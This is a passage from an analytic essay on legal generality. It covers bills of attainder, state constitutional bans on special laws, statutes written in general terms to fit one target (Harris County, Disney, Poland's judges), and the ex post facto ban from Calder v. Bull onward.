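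Planned Parenthood moved to drop its suit at the end of January 2026, saying that after the First Circuit's decision the case was no longer the best way to help its patients, according to The Independent's *Planned Parenthood drops lawsuit against Trump administration's Medicaid cuts*. The appeals court had ruled only that the claim would probably fail, so the case ended without a final judgment on the attainder question. In a separate suit, described in KSL's *Court allows Trump-backed cuts to Planned Parenthood's Medicaid funding in 22 states*, a group of states argued instead that Congress had retroactively changed the terms on which they took part in Medicaid.

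The exclusion expired in July 2026, and clinics could bill Medicaid again, Scripps News reported in *Government funding restored for Planned Parenthood, but clinic losses remain* (2026). By then, Planned Parenthood had blamed the law for the closure of 23 clinics. Thirteen states have also blocked or tried to block Medicaid payments to the organization, according to Rosane's *Planned Parenthood Can Access Medicaid Funding After Congressional Ban Expires* (2026).

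### A statute for one pending case

Congress can also single out a party to a lawsuit. Victims of the Iranian-backed bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, and of other attacks, won billions of dollars in court judgments against Iran but could find few Iranian assets in the United States to pay them. Eventually they sued together for assets in New York that belonged to Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank. American law normally protects the assets of foreign central banks, and even after President Barack Obama froze these assets in 2012, it was unclear whether the victims could collect. Congress then passed a law that identified their case by docket number and made the assets at issue in it available to them.

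The bank argued that Congress had decided the dispute itself. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion rejected as "flawed" the assumption that laws must apply generally. Quoting *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), she wrote that legislatures usually pass general laws, but "that is by no means their only legitimate mode of action". *Plaut* had drawn support from the attainder decisions, which hold that a law must punish as well as single out to be an attainder. The punishment requirement would be pointless if singling out were always forbidden. Ginsburg also denied that the law concerned only one case, because the action combined the claims of many victims with separate judgments. She added that Congress may change the law that governs a pending case if it leaves the court to apply the new law to the facts.

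Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He warned that Congress could now "unabashedly pick the winners and losers in particular pending cases". He objected that Congress had taken over the work of a court, but he didn't say that specific laws are suspect in other settings.

Zoldan thinks Roberts should have said so. Roberts relied on the history of early state legislatures interfering in lawsuits, but Zoldan notes that these legislatures also transferred land titles, granted divorces and exempted individuals from the ordinary law. He argues that Americans had rejected all of these practices by the mid-1780s, and he reads the bans on attainders, ex post facto laws and titles of nobility as signs of a wider principle against laws about particular people. In *Plaut*, the Court had said only that it was "questionable" whether anything was wrong with such laws,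 so Zoldan treats *Bank Markazi* as the first decision to reject the principle outright.

The history probably doesn't support such a broad principle. Private bills remained common in Congress for some time after 1787, according to the Heritage Foundation essay, and people who had rejected every law about individuals would hardly have kept passing them. Steilen suggests that the attainder ban prohibits one type of private legislation. Zoldan's worry about abuse is more persuasive. The members of Congress who voted for the 2012 law knew who would gain and who would lose, and a legislature with that power could use it to help a donor win a lawsuit.

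### A veil, or a ban on trial by legislature?

Judges have mostly understood the attainder ban as a way to keep legislatures from acting as courts. The majority in *Brown* based its decision on the separation of powers, though the four dissenters denied that the ban rested on that principle. Vermeule instead focuses on what legislators know about whom a law will hurt, and treats the ban as a veil rule.

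The two readings lead to different results when a law burdens a named target for a reason other than punishment. If the main danger is that legislators know whom they are burdening, the laws about Nixon's papers, the telephone companies and Kaspersky all look suspect. If the danger is that a legislature will convict people, those laws are acceptable, because Congress could justify them without finding anyone guilty. The trial-by-legislature reading clearly describes the courts' decisions better, since they upheld all three laws. That reading also fits *Brown* better, because Congress had passed judgment on a group whose membership was still open.

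Trials by legislature are dangerous partly because of bad procedure, as when the House refused lawyers to Lovett and his colleagues. But a legislature could give the accused a lawyer and hear evidence, and some early American legislatures did hold hearings of that kind on private bills. Most people would still object if the members then invented the offense and chose the penalty with the accused in front of them. A judge also knows who the defendant is, but she has to apply a rule that other people wrote, usually before they could know whom it would apply to. Vermeule's account explains why this division of labor matters. It keeps people who know the defendant from writing the rule used to judge him.

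The readings may also differ over punishment by the executive. In 1951 Justice Hugo Black wrote that the attorney general's official list of subversive organizations had almost every quality of a bill of attainder. A majority of the Court has never adopted his view, and lower courts have rejected attainder challenges to no-fly lists and kill lists because no legislature had acted. Yet an official who compiles a blacklist knows whom she is harming, just as Congress did when it cut off Lovett's pay. According to a Georgetown Law bibliography, Steilen has used the history of the attainder ban to argue that it can apply to summary proceedings by the executive.

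## State constitutional bans on special and local laws

The federal ban on bills of attainder stops legislatures from punishing particular people, but most state constitutions also restrict laws that favor particular people. These clauses usually forbid "local or special laws." A local law applies to one part of the state, such as a single county, while a special law typically helps a particular person or company.

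### Government by private bill

In the early nineteenth century, between 70 and 90 percent of the laws state legislatures enacted applied only to identified people, organizations or places, according to *General Laws and the Emergence of Durable Political Parties* (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2025). Someone who wanted a divorce, a pension or a new road asked his representative for a law. In 1840, for example, Pennsylvania's legislature passed one act to change Elie Vallette's name and another to annul William and Anne Drayton's marriage.

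A name change doesn't harm anyone else, but some favors were valuable only because few people got them. Most states required a charter to issue banknotes, and legislators kept charters scarce. In New York, the ruling faction of the Democratic Party gave them to its supporters until its opponents won a general banking law in 1838. A legislator who votes for a general banking law may know that her friend will open a bank under it, but she can't keep his competitors out, so the law is worth much less to him than a scarce charter would be. The restraint comes from equal treatment, as in Buchanan's three-taxpayer example, and doesn't depend on uncertainty about who will benefit.

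From 1844, Pennsylvania's House set aside one day a week to vote on large batches of private bills without debate. A single objection removed a bill from the batch and effectively killed it, but members rarely objected to a colleague's bill because they could expect objections to their own in return.

### Debt, Indiana and the party bosses

The system became much more expensive when states began to build canals and railroads. New York finished the Erie Canal in 1825, and its success persuaded other states to borrow for their own projects. Eighteen states took on nearly $150 million of debt in the 1830s, according to Long's *State Constitutional Prohibitions on Special Laws*. Legislators won majorities for the big projects by adding smaller ones in other members' districts. Tolls and taxes didn't cover the interest, and in the early 1840s eight states and one territory defaulted.

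Several of these states then wrote new constitutions. The earliest banned only a few kinds of special law, such as acts that granted divorces or corporate charters. Indiana, which had defaulted in 1841, went further. Nearly 90 percent of the laws its legislature passed in the 1849–50 session were private, and a delegate to its constitutional convention complained that corporations could buy almost any measure they thought worth the money. The constitution of 1851 banned special charters and seventeen other categories of private and local bill. It also required laws to "be general and of uniform operation throughout the state" wherever a general law could apply. Nearly every state that later joined the Union put a similar requirement in its first constitution, and many older states added one in the 1870s, after railroad subsidies and another depression had caused the same damage again.

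It is puzzling that politicians gave up such a useful source of favors. Long argues that they did so because constitutional conventions were outside normal politics. Farmers and workers could win seats in them, and delegates who didn't plan to run for office again had less need of corporate money. Lamoreaux and Wallis give a less flattering account of Pennsylvania, where the campaign for reform came from the leaders of the ruling Republican Party.

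Charles Gibbons, a founder of the state's Republican Party, counted 81 general laws in 1868 against 1,274 local or private ones. But those who applauded his attack on corporate influence were largely industrialists and financiers whose businesses had benefited from such laws. Lamoreaux and Wallis think the party leaders' real worry was discipline. Local bosses decided who received private bills, so legislators answered to them. In 1868 the Republicans had needed 26 ballots to elect a speaker, although they held 54 of the 100 seats. The constitution of 1874 took these favors away from the local bosses, and the main Republican faction then controlled the state for decades. Lamoreaux and Wallis say they can't yet show that the same motives drove reform in other states.

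If this account of Pennsylvania is right, the leaders there backed a rule of generality because they could see that they would gain from it. That doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it does suggest that self-interested people can support such rules, as long as they lose more from their rivals' favors than they gain from their own.

### What the clauses say

Long cites clauses in 46 state constitutions, all except those of Connecticut, Delaware, New Hampshire and Vermont. Davidson (2017), in *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints*, counts roughly 37, but includes only constitutions that require legislation to be general.

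Many clauses list forbidden subjects. Nebraska's legislature can't pass a local or special law granting divorces, moving a county seat, protecting fish, or giving any company or person "special or exclusive privileges". North Dakota's list had 35 entries in 1889. A list is fairly easy to apply, but a legislature can still grant any favor the drafters left out.

Nebraska's constitution bans special laws on a list of subjects, then adds a catch-all that forbids them in all other cases "where a general law can be made applicable". Illinois has the catch-all without the list. It also makes whether a general law could apply "a matter for judicial determination", so legislators can't settle the question themselves.

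Uniformity rules require a law to operate in the same way throughout the state. Nevada's rule has almost the same wording as Indiana's, and both cover only cases where a general law can apply. Notice requirements are weaker, since they permit a special law if its backers announce it first. Florida requires backers to publish their intention to seek the law, unless it will take effect only after voters in the affected area approve it. Notice gives opponents a chance to organize, but it doesn't hide the beneficiary from legislators.

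Some drafters have copied these clauses with little idea of what they meant. Van Kley (2018) recounts in *Restoring Meaning to a Forgotten Provision* that the delegate who introduced Montana's clause at the state's 1972 convention described much of the previous version as "becoming obsolete".

### How courts apply them

Every court reads the clauses as allowing laws to treat some groups differently. Minnesota courts, for example, have said that a law can be general "even though it divides the subjects of its operation into classes", according to decisions collected by the Minnesota House of Representatives. Courts have to decide which classes are acceptable.

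Most state courts accept nearly all special and local laws despite these bans. Long finds that at least 29 states use the rational-basis test or an equally lax one. Under this test, which comes from federal equal protection law, a law survives if a court can think of a reasonable public purpose that it might serve. Illinois courts use it even though their constitution expressly tells them to decide whether a general law was possible. In 2007 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law that protected existing car dealers, but not businesses in other industries, from new competing franchises. It did so in barely a paragraph, without asking whether a law covering every industry would have worked.

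New York's highest court upheld tax benefits that went only to the Museum of Modern Art, reasoning that other institutions might someday qualify. In 1996, Wisconsin's highest court upheld tax exemptions for a single professional sports team, and in 2009 Alaska's approved a proposed pollution law that applied to two mines. Long thinks these may all have been sensible policies, but he criticizes the courts for never trying to find out whether the policies were favors.

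Arizona's courts apply a stricter test. In 1990 the Arizona Supreme Court reviewed a law that made it easier to remove land from towns that had annexed it. The law covered only towns below a certain size in counties above a certain size, based on the 1980 census, and twelve towns in one county qualified. The court accepted that the law was rational but struck it down because the fixed census date meant no other town could join the class. It would have allowed a class that a growing town could join, even if only one town belonged at first, which gives drafters an obvious way around the rule.

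In 2005 the Arkansas Supreme Court nominally used the rational-basis test but applied it fairly strictly. The legislature had given tax advantages to gas stations in border cities on the Mississippi but not to those in border cities on other rivers. The court accepted that a city might need help if drivers could cross a street to buy cheaper fuel in the next state, but it found no reason to distinguish one river from another and struck down the advantages.

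The Florida Supreme Court went further in *Lawnwood Medical Center v. Seeger* (2008). The board of a for-profit hospital had tried to discipline two pathologists and had repeatedly lost in court to its own medical staff. It then turned to the legislature, which passed a law giving hospital boards more power over their doctors, but only at two hospitals in St. Lucie County, both owned by the same company. Florida's constitution forbids any special law that makes a "grant of privilege to a private corporation". The company argued that control over its staff wasn't a privilege because it involved no money. The court rejected that argument based on the dictionary definition of "privilege" and struck down the whole law.

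Indiana's courts sometimes enforce the clause. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court struck down an exemption, available to only two cities, from a cap on rental-registration fees.

Schutz (2013), in *State Constitutional Restrictions on Special Legislation as Structural Restraints*, argues that courts are wrong to treat the clauses as individual rights to equal treatment. Treating them this way affects the remedy as well as the test. If a company complains that its rival received a tax break, a court concerned with equality might give the company the same break. Long objects that this only compounds the wrong, since a law passed for private gain should be void under these clauses. He is right if the aim is to discourage favors, because a legislator has less reason to propose a tax break for a friend if she fears that a court will cancel it than if she fears only that a court may extend it to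 the friend's rivals.

### Whether the clauses reduce special laws

The broadest data come from *Localism and Factionalism in American State Legislatures* (Gamm and Kousser 2007). Gamm and Kousser collected about 170,000 bills introduced in the lower houses of thirteen states, using seven sessions spaced about twenty years apart between 1880 and 1997. They call a bill special if it concerns one or a few identified localities.

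These bills still made up 17 percent of bills in the average state in 1961. Over the whole period, they accounted for 39 percent of bills in Alabama, 29 percent in New York and 22 percent in Massachusetts, but only 5 percent in Montana and 4 percent in Nebraska.

Gamm and Kousser found that special bills were more common where one party dominated the legislature and where legislators earned high salaries. In their main model, an increase in the majority party's margin from one standard deviation below average to one above went with a rise of 14.8 percentage points in the share of special bills. The same change in relative salaries went with a rise of 10.3 points. Both estimates fell but remained statistically significant when the model allowed for fixed differences between states and between years. The published version, *Broad Bills or Particularistic Policy?* (2010), uses 165,000 bills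 and reports the same two patterns.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the constitutional clauses. The 2007 model has a variable for home rule (a city's legal power to run its own affairs) but none for a ban on special laws. The sample would also make it difficult to compare states with and without a ban, because twelve of the thirteen are on Long's list. The exception is Vermont, where special bills made up 16 percent of the total, far below Alabama, which has a long set of restrictions, and about the same as Texas, which also has a clause. This comparison is too crude to show that the clauses fail, but it does show that having a clause doesn't guarantee few special bills.

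The data also miss much of what the reformers disliked. Gamm and Kousser counted bills about places, so a bill that helped one railroad might not count as special. They counted bills introduced rather than laws passed, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as one that was enacted. And several of the states had already restricted special laws by the first session they studied, in 1880 or 1881, so the data don't allow a clear comparison of the periods before and after the restrictions.

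Lamoreaux and Wallis think the change was large. Once laws had to be general, a bill that helped one interest usually affected others too, and those others had a reason to object. In *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality* (2023), they even argue that general laws helped the United States become both rich and stably democratic. Their international comparison of income per person and democracy scores shows that the richest countries tend to be strong democracies, but neither number measures how general a country's laws are. Their account of Pennsylvania is better evidence that the clauses changed how politicians worked, though it covers only one state. It is also hard to reconcile with Gamm and Kousser's results, since the Pennsylvania ban helped one party to dominate and dominance usually goes with more special bills. Gamm and Kousser's thirteen states don't include Pennsylvania, so their data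 can't resolve the conflict.

### Objections and replies

Places sometimes need laws of their own. One bill in Gamm and Kousser's data, from California in 1997, dealt with air pollution caused by Los Angeles's activities at Owens Lake, and it would be odd to write a general law about cities and lakes for that one case. Local bills also rarely move resources from the state to a locality. Only 7 percent of the 9,378 that Gamm and Kousser sampled did so, and most of the sampled bills that passed did so by overwhelming votes.

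Defenders can answer that the catch-all clauses already allow special laws where no general law would work, and that home rule lets a town settle many of its own problems without asking the legislature. These replies are persuasive for catch-alls but less so for rigid lists, which may forbid a useful local law and tempt drafters to disguise it as a general one. Long suggests another reason to worry less about special laws for towns than about those for companies. A town usually gets help through its elected representatives, while a company may get it through campaign contributions or bribes.

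The clauses may also move favors elsewhere. They bind legislatures, so agencies and courts can still give benefits to particular people. Legislators can also put a favor into a spending bill and give it a public purpose, which will satisfy a court that applies the rational-basis test.

Moving these decisions to agencies can still keep legislators from knowing who will benefit. In the 1890s, the family of an injured Massachusetts state worker had to persuade a representative to seek a payment for them, and other legislators voted for it in return for similar help. Later, legislatures passed general laws on pensions and disability benefits. An official still decides who gets the money, but she must follow criteria that legislators wrote before they knew which workers would be hurt. This is a veil of the kind Vermeule describes, though it is much weaker if the statute lets the official choose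 recipients freely. Favors in spending bills are harder to prevent, and the only real remedy is for courts to review them more closely.

The main dispute is whether courts can do that well. A judge would often have to decide whether legislators wanted to help the public or a donor, and Long concedes that a coherent standard may be impossible. He also notes that judges already look for hidden motives when an employer may have discriminated by race or a county may have tried to promote religion. But judges have abused these clauses before. In 1880 California's Supreme Court used the idea of special legislation to strike down a limit on bakers' working hours. Arizona's test is attractive partly because a judge can apply it without determining legislators' motives, although careful drafters can avoid it.

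### What they add to federal law

The federal Constitution has no equivalent of these clauses. *Bank Markazi* confirmed that Congress may legislate about particular parties, and the attainder ban applies only to laws that punish them. The state clauses also cover laws that benefit particular parties. The law in *Lawnwood* punished nobody, and a federal court could probably have upheld it under the Equal Protection Clause by accepting the legislature's claim that it made patients safer. Florida's court could strike it down because it gave a privilege to one company.

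## General wording written to fit one target

A legislature that has to write in general terms can still aim at one target by describing it instead of naming it. Hayek's example is the German tariff of 1902, which set a special rate of duty for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 meters above sea level that spent at least a month each summer at 800 meters or more. Germany had promised other trading partners that they would share any concession it made to one country, so it could not offer a lower rate to Switzerland alone. Danish farmers formally had the same right to the special rate as Swiss ones, but cattle reared in Denmark could not qualify because the country's highest hill is only about 170 meters. Because the promise was between governments, a country that felt cheated would have complained through diplomats rather than in a German court.

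When a rule is written in general terms to fit one target, its wording doesn't reveal the problem. *Strong Version of the Rule of Law* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's suggestion that generality means treating like cases alike, with the rule itself determining which cases are alike. By that standard, a customs officer who charged one rate for every Alpine cow and another for every lowland cow was applying a general rule. To find the target, a court has to look at who fits the description and why the drafter chose it.

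### How many criteria it takes

Suppose a drafter wants to reach one person and describes her with yes-or-no facts, such as whether she owns land or was born before 1980. If each fact is true of half the population and independent of the others, each criterion halves the group that fits, so k criteria leave a share of 1/2^k. Twenty criteria leave about 1 person in a million. Twenty-nine leave about 1 in 537 million, which is enough to single out one person in a country of 330 million. Twenty-eight would fall just short, at about 1 in 268 million.

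The target always stays in the class because the drafter chose facts that are true of her. If the drafter uses k independent facts, each true of half of a population of N, an average of (N − 1)/2^k other people will also fit.

| Number of halving criteria | Others who fit, on average, among 1 million people | Others who fit, on average, among 330 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 977 | 322,266 |
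| 20 | 0.95 | 315 |
| 29 | 0.002 | 0.61 |
| 35 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |

With 20 criteria and a million people, the target has about a 39 percent chance of being alone in the class. A drafter who wanted to be 99 percent sure of this in advance would need 27 criteria, or 35 for a population of 330 million. She can instead check who fits before the vote and add another criterion if anyone unwanted is still in the class.

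Facts about people overlap, which makes it harder to single out one person. Most yacht owners also own a house, so a drafter who has already specified a yacht gains little by adding a house. But she can use rarer facts. If each criterion is true of one person in ten, nine independent criteria are enough to single out one person among 330 million. The main difficulty is finding the right facts, and software that searches public records could reduce it.

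Places and companies are easier to isolate than people because anyone can rank them by size. A law can single out the largest city or company by setting a threshold between its size and that of the second largest. It can single out any other with a minimum and a maximum, unless two are the same size. When a legislature does this with the populations of cities or counties, lawyers call the result a population bracket.

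### Harris County

In 2023, Texas abolished the appointed office of elections administrator in any "county with a population of more than 3.5 million" (quoted in Houston Landing's *Texas Supreme Court rules against Harris County, returns election duties to clerk*). Only Harris County, which includes Houston, was that large. It had about 4.7 million people in the 2020 census, and Dallas County, the next largest, had 2.6 million, so almost any threshold between those numbers would have had the same effect. The administrator's duties passed to two elected officials, the county clerk and the tax assessor-collector.

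Harris County sued under the state constitution's restrictions on local laws. Christian Menefee, the county attorney, said the law "will never apply to another county", according to Southeast Texas Record's *Harris County seeks emergency order from Texas Supreme Court over election law*. He may have been exaggerating, since Dallas County would reach the threshold around 2050 if it kept growing at its 2010s rate of about 10 percent a decade. But it would first have to grow by 34 percent, so few of the legislators who voted for the law in 2023 needed to consider how it would affect Dallas.

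A trial judge, Karin Crump, ruled that the law was unconstitutional and unfairly targeted Harris County, Ballotpedia News reported. The state appealed. The Texas Supreme Court let the law take effect in the meantime and scheduled arguments for November 28 (The Texas Tribune, *Texas Supreme Court lets state law eliminating Harris County elections chief stand*, 2023). The county dropped its challenge after the law took effect, according to Texas Scorecard, a conservative outlet, so the court never decided whether the bracket was lawful.

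### Disney as a friend and as an enemy

Florida used general wording first to protect the Walt Disney Company and then to punish it.

In 2021, Florida restricted how social media companies could remove, rank and comment on their users' posts. The law applied only to companies with $100 million in revenue or 100 million monthly participants, and it exempted any company that owned a large theme park in the state. State law defined such a park by its acreage and number of visitors, without naming any company. Disney qualified, and so did Comcast, which owns Universal Orlando. The exempt class was open, since other companies could have joined it by buying a large enough park.

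An exemption is harder to notice than a narrow law. Because the burden falls on a whole industry, a court that looks only at the people regulated will see a broad class and may miss the small group the legislature exempted.

A federal judge did notice this exemption when he blocked most of the law in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021). At oral argument, he asked the state's lawyers to justify it under intermediate scrutiny, a test that requires an important public purpose, and they could offer no theory under which it would survive. The state replied that he should then strike down only the exemption. He doubted that he could, because that would impose the law on "favored Florida businesses" that the legislature had apparently been unwilling to burden.

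The judge could be this strict because the law regulated speech. He held that treating otherwise identical speakers differently was enough to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. A law that favored theme park owners over other hotel owners would probably have received the much gentler rational-basis test. In 2024, the Supreme Court sent the speech case back for a fuller comparison of the law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) leaves the dispute for trial.

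In 2022, Disney's chief executive opposed a Florida law restricting classroom discussion of sexual orientation and gender identity. That April, the legislature repealed the theme park exemption. It also voted to dissolve every independent special district (a local government with a limited job) created by a special act before November 5, 1968, the date of the state's current constitution, unless the state had since re-established the district. These districts included Reedy Creek, which was created in 1967, governed the 25,000 acres around Walt Disney World, and was in practice controlled by Disney. A 2023 law kept the district but let the governor appoint its board.

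Disney sued, arguing that Governor Ron DeSantis and the legislature had punished it for its speech. Judge Allen Winsor dismissed the case in January 2024. He accepted that the changes worked to Disney's "significant detriment", according to ABA Journal's *Judge dismisses Disney suit against DeSantis over special tax district*. But he held that a company can't challenge a law that is constitutional on its face by pointing to lawmakers' motives, as quoted in Marco News' *Judge rejects Disney's federal lawsuit against Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis* (2024). The laws did not mention Disney and also affected others. Winsor declined to work out "just how many others a law must cover", Law & Crime reported. Disney appealed but dropped the case later that year after reaching an agreement with the new board.

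An opinion piece in National Review defended the ruling by comparing it with an earlier case from Georgia. A school board there had stopped payroll deductions for members of one teachers' union. Because the text named the union, a court could find a retaliatory motive without asking what individual board members had believed. The piece concedes that everybody knew the quarrel with Disney was the "moving force" behind the Florida law, but its text also affected a handful of other districts.

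The comparison may describe the law correctly, but it also shows drafters that they can get around the law by leaving out the target's name and including some bystanders. The Florida legislators had little to lose by including a few small districts that nobody had quarreled with. If anything, this is worse than naming the target, because it harms the bystanders too.

### Polish judges over 65

Poland's ruling party lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 in a law that took effect in 2018. Almost every judge expects to reach 65, so the law was general by nearly any definition. But it also applied to judges already on the court, whose birthdays legislators could look up. It threatened 27 of the 72 judges with early retirement, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year term under the constitution ran until 2020.

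A judge who wanted to stay past 65 could ask the President of Poland for permission. No binding criteria governed the President's decision, and no court could review it. The government said it was aligning the judges' retirement age with the general retirement age.

In *Commission v Poland* in June 2019, the EU Court of Justice ruled that Poland's change to judges' retirement age violated the principle that judges can't be removed from office. By then Poland had reinstated the judges, following an interim order from the court. The court accepted that a country may change retirement ages, but it seriously doubted the government's explanation, partly because of the explanatory memorandum attached to the bill. The President's discretion over exemptions also strengthened the impression that the real aim was to remove a group of judges chosen in advance. This inference seems right, because a government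 that only wanted a uniform retirement age would have had no reason to let a politician decide which judges were exempt.

### Tests for a hidden target

Some of these laws are easy to recognize as targeted if you know the politics, but a court needs a test it can apply to any law.

A court could ask whether anyone else can realistically enter the class. This is stricter than the closed-class test, which a drafter can satisfy with a purely theoretical possibility. The cattle tariff fails the stricter test, since no Danish farm will ever be at 300 meters, and so does the dissolution of the special districts, since nobody can now create one before 1968. The Texas bracket probably fails too, though a court would have to decide whether a wait of nearly thirty years is realistic. But the Polish law passes, because other judges will turn 65. A law requiring evacuation plans for towns near a nuclear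 power station would also fail in a state that has only one station and will never build another, even though that station is a legitimate class of one, as the Supreme Court thought Nixon was.

A court could instead compare the criteria with the law's stated purpose. The theme park exemption fits poorly, since owning a theme park has nothing to do with how a company treats its users' posts. The Texas law is less clear. Harris County's *Plaintiffs Second Amended Petition and Application for Temporary and Permanent Injunction* (2023) points out that nine of the ten largest counties in Texas used elections administrators. The law let eight of them keep the office, which is odd if the office worked badly in big counties. But Talk Radio 960's *Texas Supreme Court ruling allows election reform law to go into effect* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Paul Bettencourt, also wanted to address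 election failures specifically in Harris County. The threshold fits that purpose perfectly. A legislature can always pass this test by describing its purpose narrowly enough, unless the court also asks whether the purpose is proper.

Comparing criteria with purposes can also make legitimate laws look targeted, because most thresholds are rough. The judge in the social media case objected that Florida had given no other reason for regulating only the largest companies. A legislature could have had a good reason, since complying with detailed rules may cost a small company more than it can afford. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties only on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, and hardly anyone would call that a disguised attack on a single firm.

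A sudden change of wording can be another clue that a law was written for one target. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about zoning and race, the Supreme Court said it would have been more suspicious if the town had suddenly rezoned the land after learning of plans for integrated housing there. Florida's treatment of Disney looks suspicious for the same reason. The legislature created the theme park exemption in 2021 and repealed it the next year, with no apparent change in theme parks or social media to explain the reversal. But a sudden change can also be a reasonable response to a newly discovered danger, as when a legislature tightens the rules for large dams the week the state's only large dam cracks. And if a drafter picks a threshold that fits the target on the first attempt, there is no change for a court to notice.

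Vermeule suggests that a durability requirement could make disguised favors less tempting. If courts can enforce generality only imperfectly, a general-sounding law that helps a friend is more attractive when legislators can repeal it after the friend has benefited. If Florida's legislators had known that the exemption would last ten years, they would have had to consider that Disney might become an opponent. But a durability requirement would also keep bad laws in force, which is a serious drawback.

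The test closest to the purpose of a veil rule is whether the legislature would have passed the law without that target. Florida's 2022 law probably fails, given the timing. But so does the evacuation law, since nobody would have written it without the power station. A court also has to apply the test to each clause separately, or it will miss favors. Florida might well have regulated social media without any theme parks in the state, and only the exemption depended on them.

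Under a better version, a judge would ask whether the legislature would have passed the same law if the target had been a political ally. The evacuation law would survive this test, because a reactor is equally dangerous whoever owns it. For Harris County, the judge would ask whether Texas Republicans would have abolished the office after similar failures in a large county run by their own party. Nobody can observe that case, so the judge would have to infer the answer from what legislators said and did. Harris County claimed that the drafter and the House sponsor had openly intended to single it out. But a court that relied on such statements would mostly catch candid legislators, because more careful ones would say less.

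None of these tests is reliable alone, and the EU court was probably right to consider several signs together. The new retirement age had a plausible purpose and would eventually apply to every judge. But its immediate effect on sitting judges, combined with the President's power to choose which of them could stay, made the explanation hard to believe. Poland could have avoided most of the suspicion by applying the lower age only to judges appointed after the law passed, because legislators wouldn't have known who those judges would be.

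## Prospectivity: making the rule before the events

A lower retirement age that applied only to future Polish judges would have been a prospective rule. Vermeule calls prospectivity the simplest way to make lawmakers uncertain, because predicting the future is harder than observing the past.

Suppose a governing party wants to jail a rival who took campaign money from abroad last year, when doing so was legal. If the party can make last year's donations a crime, its legislators can first check the records to confirm that the rival took foreign money and their friends didn't. A ban on future foreign donations is much less useful to them, because one of their friends might break it and the rival can avoid prison by refusing the money.

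Prospectivity gives a rival the chance to obey, which protects him even if the legislators know they are targeting him. Part of its benefit therefore doesn't depend on uncertainty about whom the law will affect. But this protection is weak when obeying is almost as bad for the target as the punishment. If a legislature bans the central rite of a small religion, starting next month, every legislator knows whom the ban will hurt, and the believers can avoid punishment only by giving up the rite.

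A prospective law lets citizens know the rule and the penalty before they act. Vermeule argues that it still leaves legislators uncertain about who will break it.

### Three explanations of the ex post facto ban

The United States Constitution does not require all laws to be prospective. Its best-known prospectivity rule is the ban on ex post facto laws, which Vermeule interprets as a veil rule of limited scope.

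An older explanation is that people deserve fair notice of what the law forbids. In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas cites the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it cruel to punish someone who couldn't have foreseen that his act would become a crime. Blackstone considered this even more unreasonable than the Roman emperor Caligula's practice of writing his laws in tiny letters and hanging them on high pillars.

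Vermeule finds the notice explanation circular, because if the Constitution allowed retroactive criminal laws, more people would expect them. He also finds the explanation morally unattractive when it is used to protect someone who tortured and murdered his own children, since that person should have known how the public's representatives would react.

The charge of circularity overlooks the uncertainty that retroactive crimes create. People who expected them wouldn't be surprised, but they couldn't know which acts were safe. James Iredell, who later joined the Supreme Court, valued the ban for the security it gave people. Vermeule's moral objection is stronger, especially when notice is used to explain why a legislature can't increase the punishment for a past crime, since a murderer already knew that murder was illegal. The veil explanation handles this case better, because legislators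 can find out who is already in prison.

Krent (1996), in *The Puzzling Boundary Between Criminal and Civil Retroactive Lawmaking*, offers a third explanation, which also accounts for why the ban covers only criminal laws. As Vermeule summarizes it, felons can't vote, often have no money, and are too stigmatized to attract political allies. People burdened by retroactive civil laws usually have money and allies, so they need less help from judges. Krent (1997), in *Should Bouie Be Buoyed?*, adds that legislators are too willing to penalize unpopular groups in order to please contributors and voters.

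Vermeule replies that this explains the ban on lengthening convicted prisoners' sentences better than it explains the core of the ban, which is on creating new crimes retroactively. A person who could be prosecuted under a new retroactive law has not yet been convicted and can still vote. But his vote may not help him much if the public already despises what he did, because politicians may not want to be seen defending him. Krent's account does include the stigma of a threatened conviction.

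Deportation is a harder case for Krent. *Rethinking Retroactive Deportation Laws and the Due Process Clause* (Morawetz 1998) describes two 1996 laws that made criminal convictions much more likely to lead to deportation. The government applied them to permanent residents who could not or would not have been deported under the law when they were convicted. These people couldn't vote in federal elections and had criminal records, so they were about as politically weak as Krent's felons. But the ex post facto ban didn't protect them, because courts classify deportation as civil.

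### *Calder v. Bull* and its four categories

The ban's limits come from an inheritance dispute in Connecticut. Normand Morison left his property to his wife, Abigail, but a probate court rejected his will without telling her. Connecticut then changed its inheritance rules and the couple's son died, so without a valid will the property would go to Morison's blood relatives, the Calders. In 1795 the legislature granted Abigail and her new husband, Caleb Bull, another hearing, and they won. The Calders complained that the legislature had passed an ex post facto law.

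In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court rejected their claim. The legislature had reopened a court's decision and hadn't attached consequences to anything the Calders had done. Most of the justices also said that the ban covers only criminal punishment. Justice Samuel Chase listed four kinds of law that it forbids:

1. A law that makes an innocent act a crime after someone has done it, and punishes it.
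2. A law that makes a crime more serious than it was when someone committed it.
3. A law that increases the punishment for a crime already committed.
4. A law that allows a conviction on less evidence, or different evidence, than the law required at the time of the crime.

Chase added that a legislature may make a criminal law more lenient for past offenders. This fits the notice explanation, since nobody needs a warning about a lighter sentence, but it fits the veil explanation badly, because legislators could cut the penalty for a crime their allies have just committed. The Connecticut legislators in *Calder* were not behind a veil either, since they knew that the Bulls would gain from a new hearing and the Calders might lose.

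Most modern disputes have concerned the third and fourth categories, and Krent finds that the Court has enforced the third strictly. Florida, for example, gave prisoners credits toward early release to relieve overcrowding, then in 1992 denied the credits to people who had committed certain serious crimes. In *Lynce v. Mathis* (1997), the Court held that the state couldn't apply the change to earlier crimes because it kept prisoners locked up for longer, regardless of the legislature's purpose.

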